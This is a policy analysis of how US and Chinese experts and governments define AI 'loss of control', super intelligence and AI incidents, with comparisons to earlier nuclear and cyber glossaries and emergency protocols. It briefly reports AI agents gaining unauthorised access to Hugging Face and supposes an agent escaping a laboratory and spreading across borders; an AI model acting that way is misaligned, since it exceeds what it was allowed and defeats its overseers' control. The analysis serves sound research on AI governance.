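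The sentence on testing could cause a more practical misunderstanding, because an American reader might conclude that the Chinese government already requires developers to test for loss of control. The Chinese sentence contains no word for an obligation, and it comes from a non-binding framework. American negotiators who misread it might think they were being asked to match an existing Chinese rule.

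The English phrase "no established definition" is better. The Chinese sentence is too absolute, since Li goes on to quote a definition of "behavioural loss of control" from the white paper on agents.

These are all differences in wording that a careful editor could quickly remove. None of them suggests that the Chinese experts hold different positions in Chinese and English.

### Two tests from international law

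Li ends with two legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. He does not name the cases behind them, but international lawyers would recognise both.

"Effective control" comes from *Nicaragua v. United States*, a 1986 International Court of Justice case. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not by itself make the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

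"Overall control" comes from *Prosecutor v. Tadić*, an appeal that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in 1999. The judges had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which would make the conflict international. They ruled that a state controls an organised armed group if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training or equipping it. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the state had ordered particular acts.

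The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, but it kept the effective control test for deciding whether a state was responsible for a group's crimes.

Li's account of overall control follows *Tadić* closely. His account of effective control is stricter than the law because it requires proof of direct orders. In the 2007 judgment, the court treated a state's instructions and its effective control as alternatives. A government that closely ran an operation could therefore be responsible even if nobody found a written order for the crime.

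Li then suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group. The analogy does not work well for recognising loss of control, because the courts examined a relationship after the fact to decide who should answer for what had happened. Anyone dealing with a dangerous AI system needs to know whether people can steer or stop it now.

Under the overall control test, a company that designed and trained an AI agent, paid for its computers and planned its task would count as controlling the agent even if nobody could shut it down. Li's version of effective control has the opposite fault. A delivery robot doing exactly what its owner wants would fail the test because nobody gives it a direct order for each turn it makes.

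The law also treats a militia differently from a machine. Militia commanders can understand an order and refuse it, so courts ask how much a state directed them. When soldiers launch a drone, their state is responsible for what they do, so no court needs to ask whether the state had effective control of the drone. If a private group launched the drone, the court would ask about the state's control over the group.

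The analogy is more useful for arguing about responsibility after an incident, particularly if AI agents come to act as independently as a militia. But if anything less than effective control counted as loss of control, a government could excuse itself by claiming that its AI system had acted without a direct order and was therefore out of control. The Chinese experts would presumably reject that excuse, because they wrote in 2024 that humans must bear final responsibility. Li's analogy therefore conflicts with his own definition on a point of doctrine, and the American entry contains nothing comparable.

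### How many meanings the Chinese term has

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that there are many Chinese definitions of "loss of control". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cited Qian's point before the two governments met, and added that either side could always find a way to refuse a definition. Li's paper supports Qian's point, because in seven pages it uses the same word for a faulty agent, a system that people cannot stop, a self-aware machine competing for power, and weapons knowledge in the hands of terrorists.

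The related word 可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", has other meanings. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that control in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. "Secure and controllable" (安全可控, ānquán kěkòng) was a phrase in Chinese technology policy long before the current debate, as Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo discussed on the Sinica Podcast. If control means not depending on foreign suppliers, a Chinese hospital could lose control of an American model that follows every instruction, because the model's owner could withdraw the service.

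Li's entry also touches on political control. He recommends filters for large AI models, partly to keep their output "controllable" and compliant. An American engineer might install the same filters to stop a model from revealing personal data. In China, compliance also includes following the state's rules on political content. An engineer there could reasonably describe a chatbot that broke those rules as 失控, especially because Li's general definition of the word includes departures from "established rules". His definition for AI refers only to human objectives, but a Chinese developer's objectives would normally include obeying the state's rules.

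Arcesati thinks that when Chinese leaders now use 失控 for AI, they probably mean that systems misbehave. She is not convinced that they mean the alignment risks that worry the international AI safety community. She also describes an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal that seems to favour a wider idea of human control, including preserving human judgement and power as people rely more on AI. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control. A Chinese official with this wider meaning in mind and an American worried about an agent that resists shutdown could both call for "human control" but want different safeguards. The American would need a reliable way to stop the agent, while the Chinese official might want to limit which decisions people hand over to AI.

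## The two governments' own vocabulary, 2024 to 2026

The experts' glossaries do not bind either government. Officials have held their own talks on AI since 2024, and their statements use fewer and vaguer terms. Since September 2026, the two governments have used different names for the technology.

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, three months before the first glossaries appeared. The plan for the talks came from a meeting in Woodside, California, the previous November. Xi Jinping had appeared serious there about setting up an emergency channel for AI, so the Americans arrived in Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an American attempt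 to hold China back.

The newspaper does not give the nationalities of these four people. Both former officials it names are American, and they explain the Chinese attitude differently. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders cared more about spreading AI through their economy than about building artificial general intelligence, so they found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in general intelligence or so unaware of its risks. He says that China has fallen behind because its laboratories lack computing power, and that its technologists follow American work closely.

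On either account, a glossary would have made little difference in Geneva. The Chinese delegates seem to have understood what the Americans meant by runaway AI, but thought the subject irrelevant or suspected a motive for raising it. Sullivan says they naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

The two presidents agreed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The Los Angeles Times reported that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, describes the agreement more narrowly and more accurately, as requiring that decisions on the use of these weapons stay in human hands.

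Command and control includes much more than the decision to launch. If AI software analyses radar data and warns officers that missiles are approaching, it is part of the command and control system, even though the president still controls the decision to fire back. The leaders' wording allows such software, but an inspector who relied on the newspaper's version might report it as a violation.

### Before the Beijing summit

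Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The model alarmed both governments. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel. One senior American official said its form and degree of formality were "yet to be determined". At the summit, the two presidents agreed to an AI dialogue.

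Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times just before the summit that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

Unofficial experts were already working on what such talks might cover. In April 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made a visit to discuss loss of control. A Center for American Progress paper on pacing frontier AI proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat", a phrase taken from a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television.

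Choosing a phrase from the Chinese state broadcaster was shrewd, since Chinese officials would find it awkward to reject. But the phrase might be even harder to define than "loss of control". "Genuine" implies that some supposed threats are not, and the governments already disagree about which ones. Washington justifies its chip restrictions on security grounds that Beijing does not accept. "Security" also raises the problem of 安全 again, which the original post probably used. An American might take a "security threat" to mean a hacker or a hostile state, while a Chinese official could include a system that fails without being attacked.

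### One agreement with two names

Officials next discussed AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both mainly handle economic matters, led it.

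Shortly before the presidents met in Washington, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, listed out-of-control agents (失控智能體) among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common view. The Chinese delegation had dismissed that subject in Geneva. The list is the newspaper's summary, not a joint agenda, but it suggests that officials no longer considered the danger academic.

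The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on the same points.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
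| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The texts are so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. The one persistent difference is the word for the technology. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) repeated the claim as fact.

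The Chinese text gives little support for an agreement on what to call the subject. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but that is a courtesy, not a promise to use the term too. The foreign ministry kept "AI" in the names of both the dialogue and the channel. This is the only agreement in the September texts that resembles a definition, and the two governments reported it differently.

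The difference soon appeared in Chinese-language news reports. On 10 November, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York of "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, translated "SI" as 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI. iFeng's report on the same speech, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), used 超级智能, "super intelligence". Readers of Sputnik's Chinese report would think that Bessent wanted to talk about AI in general, while iFeng's readers might think he wanted to talk about machines that surpass humans.

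The translators changed more than the name. In Sputnik's Chinese version, Bessent announces a new *round* of dialogue (新一轮对话), which suggests that an existing dialogue is continuing. Bessent also hoped to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). iFeng's version uses 规范 (guīfàn), which can mean norms or standards. A Chinese official who expected standards might prepare to negotiate rules, even though an American who offers best practices expects the other side to adopt whichever ones it finds useful.

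### A word for every AI system

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If the word covers all AI, officials have no short name for the systems that worry those researchers most.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* contains both meanings. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, follows the White House in using "SI" for AI. But the article also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a future superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". Ansari presumably also means future systems, since in the White House's sense her ban would cover all AI, including spam filters.

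The ambiguity of "SI" matters more for the incident channel. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and spread through computers in the other country, a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred because the agent was not superintelligent. If "SI" means AI, the channel covers the escaped agent, but also trivial errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a museum. The Chinese "AI incident" is just as broad, but it can't be read as covering only superintelligence.

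In the Chinese glossary of August 2024, "SI" has a third meaning, swarm intelligence. A Chinese officer who consulted the glossary during an incident might think that an American call about "SI" concerned drones.

The White House's use of "SI" as a synonym could confuse people who join the work later or receive only a short message, such as a duty officer at a ministry or an engineer at a power company. Diplomats who work on the subject every day surely understand it. Another VOA report, on the plans for a hotline, uses "advanced super intelligence" to distinguish the most capable systems from the rest, though "advanced" would be nearly redundant if "super intelligence" had the researchers' meaning. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article on a news aggregator, reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence when they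 met in November but did not go into a specific definition.

### What counts, and who answers

The September texts set up a channel without specifying when either government should use it. Berkowitz noted at once that the governments had left it unclear which incidents would qualify and what they would tell each other. In written comments to AFP carried by The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, said "incident" could mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash.

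Even the short descriptions of the channel vary. Gilad Abiri, in the Chinese business magazine Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026), calls it a channel for "AI-*related* incidents" (人工智能相关事件). That wording would include Wu's stolen model, which "AI incidents" might leave out because the AI itself did nothing. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, describes a channel for "major sudden incidents" (重大突發事件), a phrase that might exclude a model that leaked slowly over several months.

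The channel also seems to let the governments warn each other without obliging them to do so. In Sputnik's summary of Bessent's speech, either side is *able* to warn the other promptly. The quoted texts contain no requirement to call, no deadline for calling, and no stated consequence for staying silent.

Three experts told VOA what might trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. Investigators can establish unauthorised access from computer logs, often before they know how much damage the agent did. But agents may break into minor websites often, and governments would soon tire of calls about incidents that harmed nobody.

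Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments will probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shutting down a hospital. This threshold would filter out trivial cases, but it would also delay some of the most useful warnings, because it would exclude an agent that had entered a hospital's network but not yet disrupted anything. The governments could combine a brief automatic notice after any intrusion with a call between officials if the intrusion caused harm.

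Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents by their origin, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The research category could include an event inside a laboratory that had not affected the other country, so it would give the earliest warning and require the most disclosure. A government can warn about attacks by criminals on its own territory, but it will not report an attack that it ordered. During the first hours of an incident, officials may not know which category applies.

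Triolo argues that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, because a government cannot report an incident that its own companies have concealed. Only then could the two governments agree on a threshold for notifying each other. This order is practical, since even a perfect definition of "incident" would not help officials if companies did not tell them what had happened.

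Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China Central Television, made suggestions for the November talks in a post that Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It argued that the talks should first settle what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviours count as "serious loss of control" (严重失控). After that, it wanted rules on which incidents governments must report, how soon, with what information, and with what consequences if they fail to. These suggestions were the account's own, though it had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations.

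According to the post, nobody can build up a record of cases without notification, or see how the risks develop without that record. If so, officials could reverse the order, first exchanging information about a handful of past incidents and then agreeing on categories. VOA's experts thought a first exchange of this kind would already show that both governments were serious. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the most realistic aim for November was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them within its own system.

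The quoted texts also do not specify who would answer a call. He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue, but they cannot be expected to be on call to interpret server logs. Triolo thinks governments would need dedicated technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson proposes sending messages quickly to the two presidents if an incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. These proposals are compatible if the technical staff know when to alert a president, which again requires a threshold.

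A hotline may not be enough even if the other side answers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called a hotline a possible step in the right direction. But he found it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The caller might have to reveal how the agents worked or what they were built to do, and Triolo says whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well the governments protect such information.

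Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, has broader doubts. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, neither country has much reason to accept restraints, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in dialogue for building confidence and understanding the risks. His argument would apply most strongly to a treaty, which Chan also considers very unlikely. Agreeing on a list of incidents that warrant a telephone call would require much less of either government, although both would still have to admit embarrassing failures.

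Abiri argues that incident notification only helps after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Exchanging testing practices, as Bessent wants, would be a step toward this but would impose no duty on developers.

### "Human control" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent announced the most specific result on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

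The requirement for human involvement would cover any military decision, but Bessent did not say how much involvement is required. The ban on autonomy is stricter but covers only "major" actions. If a drone found and attacked a single truck, the attack might not count as "major", and an officer who glanced at a screen might count as involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

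Bessent's wording does not settle whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every attack, a question Centrum.cz raises. The two glossaries of 2024 had already differed on this point in their entries on meaningful human control.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defined which decisions must stay with humans. He also thought there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Such scenarios might help more than another general formula, since officers could compare their answers to each one.

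According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported on 20 November that the White House had not released an account of the meeting. The Chinese account contains a different commitment. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This covers every kind of AI but does not mention military decisions. The presidents may well have agreed orally on what Bessent described, but Chinese officers have no published Chinese text recording that agreement.

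Rediff, citing the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the same remark by Xi with "security risks" instead of "safety risks". Both "security" and "safety" almost certainly translate 安全.

### Did the November exchange happen?

Both September texts promised another exchange by the end of November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents' conversation does not seem to have counted as the dialogue itself, because on the 24th Abiri still described the next round as due in November. The United Daily News reported a date of 27 November and said that officials were preparing the meeting within the trade talks. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the date. By 4 December, there was no published report that the meeting had taken place or been postponed.

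The connection with trade may have made the schedule fragile, because the same two officials lead the talks on both trade and AI. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. On 25 November, two days before the reported AI meeting, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting between the presidents, so these disputes had not stopped them from talking, and there is no evidence that they stopped the AI meeting.

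### Traces of the glossaries

None of the official wording quoted in these reports matches a glossary definition. "Loss of control", which both expert teams defined in January 2026, does not appear in the quoted passages on the dialogue or the channel. "Incident" does appear, but in 2025 Colin Kahl, who led the American experts, was still asking for a common classification of AI incidents.

"Human control" is the most plausible candidate because it appears in the glossaries, the nuclear statement and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. But the phrase was common in arms control long before the glossaries. A Chinese government expert committee also used the wording about keeping AI always under human control in its 2021 ethical norms for AI. Bessent's phrase "human judgment" is closer to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons than to anything the experts wrote.

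Another glossary term, "strategic stability", has become very common in official Chinese texts, but with a different meaning. For the American experts, it was about the incentives to use military force. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), an account of a trade call on 6 November, uses it to describe a "constructive" relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, to which trade is supposed to contribute. The account does not mention AI or weapons.

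The experts may have influenced the questions more than the wording. Yuyuan Tantian said it had consulted key participants in the Track II dialogue before calling for a definition of "serious loss of control". By then, both teams had published definitions of loss of control, but neither had distinguished serious cases from minor ones.

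## What earlier glossaries and emergency language between states show

American, Chinese and Russian experts were comparing definitions of nuclear and cyber terms years before Brookings and CISS wrote their parallel glossaries. Enough time has passed to check whether anyone used the earlier glossaries. Governments and industries also rely on fixed messages, numbered levels and distress calls as a shared language for emergencies. Its successes are hard to prove, but investigators have examined some of its failures closely.

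### Three glossaries written by rivals

In 2008, American scientists and a Chinese arms control group published the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*. In 2011, the American think tank EastWest Institute and Moscow State University published a Russian–American list of cyber terms. In 2015, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, or "P5") issued the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*. China coordinated the work.

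| | US–China nuclear terms (2008) | Russian–American cyber terms (2011) | P5 nuclear terms (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two groups of scientists | Private experts | A working group of five governments |
| Size | About 1,000 terms, most of them without a definition | 20 terms, and 20 more by 2014 | 227 terms, and 60 new ones in 2022 |
| Method | Matched translations, common definitions, or several meanings side by side | Jointly agreed definitions | Consensus definitions in four languages |
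| What remained unsettled | The meaning of "deterrence" in practice | Whether "security" includes the content of information | Some definitions that the group had hoped to finish by 2015 |

The American and Chinese scientists had been meeting for almost 20 years, with interpreters and bilingual colleagues, and still found that they understood some terms differently. Most entries only needed an agreed translation, but the scientists planned to define about 100 terms, according to the National Academies. If a term had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, they wrote a common definition. If a term had several senses within one language, they listed them. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) reported that "nuclear weapon" was given four definitions, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government.

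One of the hardest entries was 杀手锏 (shāshǒujiǎn), "assassin's mace". American strategists use the phrase for a Chinese plan to beat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, particularly in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese scientists dismissed it as American jargon until they learned that Jiang Zemin, the former president, had used it in a speech. The published entry defines it as a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly and, metaphorically, as a special skill used at a critical moment. It leaves out the military strategy, which is why Americans care about the term.

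The scientists intended to review the glossary's impact after a year. The National Academies' project page mentions such reviews but gives no findings. According to the page, the work led to the P5 glossary, and *The P5 Process* (Hoell, 2019) provides some support for a connection. A P5 official told Hoell that the five governments had discussed terms from the US–China list, but the official didn't know whether any went into the final text. The clearest documented use of the 2008 glossary is therefore as material for another glossary.

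It didn't end the confusion over strategy. Sethi (2012), in *Can China and The U.S. Speak ‘Nuclear’?*, reported that the two countries' nuclear dialogue was still being likened to "chickens talking with ducks". The South China Morning Post's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024) reported that the two sides had gradually learned through unofficial talks that they disagreed on what "deterrence" meant. The usual Chinese translation, 威慑 (wēishè), can mean both stopping an opponent from acting and forcing it to act. Western scholars call only the first of these deterrence, and the second coercion or "compellence".

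Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, doubts that anyone can distinguish deterring an enemy from compelling it during a war. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) gives his example of a country that launches a conventional attack and the defender responds with a nuclear threat. The defender would say it was deterring further aggression, while the attacker might say the threat was meant to force it to retreat. Better definitions would help the two countries describe their disagreement about the threat's purpose, but would not resolve it.

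Even a phrase that both sides understand can later change its meaning. In Sinification's translation, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, the Chinese scholar Liu Chong recalls American experts saying that the United States could accept "mutual vulnerability" with China, though it would not say so publicly. In a later dialogue, a well-known American scholar limited the phrase to a Chinese second strike with a few warheads, not dozens or hundreds. China's growing arsenal probably explains the change better than any mistake in translation.

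### What five governments could agree on

The P5 glossary shows that officials can agree on how to resolve an ambiguous word. The Chinese title of the 2008 glossary translates "nuclear security" as 核安全, but 安全 (ānquán) can mean either safety or security. The P5 officials used 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 (hé ānbǎo) for nuclear security, the same distinction that Zhao wants for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also makes this distinction in its Chinese documents, so the glossary may have recorded a change in usage rather than caused it.

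The officials had much less success defining strategic terms. Their section on "strategic policy" has one entry, on nuclear parity. The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), adds three entries to that section: not aiming missiles at anyone in peacetime, public statements of nuclear policy, and promises to help a state that suffers a nuclear attack. None of the three defines deterrence or strategic stability.

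Neither edition has legal status, and the five governments stated that the definitions commit nobody to a position. Even so, they could not agree on some of the definitions before the treaty's 2015 review conference, although they had settled on some 200 terms by 2012. Some of the definitions they published came directly from the IAEA and earlier glossaries.

The borrowed definitions and the shortage of terms about disarmament disappointed countries without nuclear weapons. One critic quoted in *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) said the exercise added "insult to injury". P5 officials replied that the idea came from US–Soviet treaty negotiations, where different readings of one term had been a practical problem. They added that when five governments adopt an old definition, they reaffirm it. This defence is fair for technical terms, because negotiators who want to limit submarine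 missiles must know which missiles count.

Several officials told Hoell that the most interesting part of the glossary was what it left out, because the failed discussions taught each government how the others thought. This is plausible, and it resembles the case for parallel glossaries. But when Hoell asked, none of the officials could recall any country's position on any of the disputed terms, which they said was because too much time had passed since the last meeting. If nobody writes down what participants learn, their successors will have to learn it again. The Brookings and CISS teams did publish their differences.

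The glossary also did little for the 2015 review conference that received it. The conference ended without a final document, largely because states disagreed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, a dispute that no definition could have resolved.

### The Russian–American cyber list

The cyber experts began by disagreeing about how broad their subject was. Russians see cybersecurity as part of a larger subject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian, US experts develop common definitions of cybersecurity terms*. Russian officials usually speak of "information security", which can include hostile news and propaganda as well as attacks on computers. American officials fear that a treaty on information security would give governments an excuse for censorship.

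The experts started with "cyber" terms, such as "cyberspace" and "cyber attack". They defined cyberspace as "an electronic medium" for information, according to Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011). Both sides could accept this definition because it leaves open whether a hostile website is a security threat. EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* presented the 20 terms as a prerequisite for "rules of the road for cyber conflict". *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* (Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues, 2014) added another 20.

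No rules for conduct in cyberspace followed. US and Russian contributors to Russia Matters, an American website, thought mistrust and sharply different approaches made a binding agreement impossible, but they still wanted cyber terms clarified "as much as possible".

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin did make one practical agreement, to use an existing nuclear communications link for urgent messages about cyber incidents. Their statement referred to "information and communications technologies", so they did not have to choose between "cybersecurity" and "information security". They did not need any of the experts' definitions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the experts' list influenced them.

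### Messages with blanks to fill in

A communications link connects the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in the US State Department and the Russian Defence Ministry. The centres opened in 1988 and operate around the clock. They mostly handle routine notices and are separate from the hotline between the two countries' leaders.

The two governments agreed in advance on a template for each kind of notice, with fixed items in a fixed order. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires each side to announce a long-range ballistic missile launch at least 24 hours ahead and to give the planned date, launch area and expected area of impact. When a duty officer in Washington fills in these items, a counterpart in Moscow already knows what each one means and doesn't have to interpret a diplomat's choice of words.

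The templates depend on definitions that negotiators had already debated at length. The treaties specify which missiles count, so an officer doesn't have to decide on the spot whether a rocket is "strategic".

Under New START, the last US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia then stopped sending those notices but said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Officials used the system heavily, and its simplest message, the launch notice, outlasted a much more ambitious treaty. This record doesn't show that the system prevented a war, and nobody can count the false alarms that would have occurred without it.

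A clear and correct notice can also fail to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia and other countries. Russian officials did not pass the notice on to their radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

The cyber link has had at least one important test, on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. The Russians received and understood the message, but nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it changed what Russia did. The link was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but officials were using it to deliver a threat, and a template does not help much with that.

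The United States and China have no equivalent pair of centres, but their navies share a smaller set of signals. In April 2014, both navies joined others around the Pacific in adopting the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives captains safety procedures and short standard signals for telling another ship what they are doing or about to do. Captains can use these without agreeing on who owns the surrounding waters. The code is voluntary, so a captain who wants to intimidate another ship can ignore it.

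### From an accident to a level

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale reduces a complicated event to a number from 0 to 7. The IAEA and an agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development introduced it in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster. Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are called "accidents". Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

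National officials rate an event separately by its effects on people and the environment, by the damage to barriers that contain radiation inside the plant, and by how many layers of protection failed, even if nobody was harmed. They report the highest of the three levels. For example, if a worker receives more radiation than the legal limit for a year, the event is level 2 even if the reactor is undamaged and nothing leaks out. Countries that use the scale agree to tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above, normally within 24 hours.

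A level quickly tells foreign officials and journalists roughly how serious an accident is, even if they don't understand reactor design, but it can only reflect what the officials assigning it know at the time. After the Fukushima disaster began on 11 March 2011, Japanese regulators first rated the accident at level 4. Within the first few days, the head of France's nuclear regulator publicly put it at about level 6. On 18 March, Japanese regulators raised their rating to 5 for each of three reactors. On 12 April, they treated the damage as a single event and rated it at 7, the same level as Chernobyl.

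Both regulators used the same published scale, but their ratings differed because they had little information from inside the plant and judged it differently, and because the scale offered little guidance on several reactors failing together. The IAEA warns against using the scale to decide on an emergency response. At Fukushima, reactor cores melted in the first days, but the rating did not reach level 7 until a month after the accident began, too late to guide evacuations.

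### "Priority" and "emergency"

On 25 January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel on its way to New York and crashed on Long Island. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. Controllers had kept the aircraft circling for more than an hour because of bad weather and heavy traffic.

About 50 minutes before the crash, the first officer told a controller "I think we need priority". Asked how long the flight could keep circling, he said about five minutes and added that it could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport. The next controllers heard about the five minutes but not about the request for priority or Boston, and they handled the flight as an ordinary arrival.

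After the crew missed their first attempt to land, the captain told the first officer, in Spanish, to declare an emergency. The first officer told the tower that they would try again and that they were running out of fuel, but he didn't use the word "emergency". A controller then described a long route back to the runway and asked whether that was all right for their fuel. The first officer answered, "I guess so", and the engines stopped a few minutes later.

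American controllers had a set procedure for an aircraft that declared an emergency, but none for one that asked for "priority". The first officer may have thought the two words meant the same thing. A Boeing bulletin had told crews to request "priority handling" when fuel was very low. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to communicate the emergency. It also listed the lack of "standardized understandable terminology" for low fuel as a contributing factor.

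This crash is the best evidence among these cases that a single word can matter in an emergency, because investigators had recordings and could follow the message from one person to the next. But it is only one crash, and the crew might have landed safely if they had asked for the weather earlier or if controllers had asked better questions. A tired first officer might also have hesitated over any word that sounded like an admission of failure.

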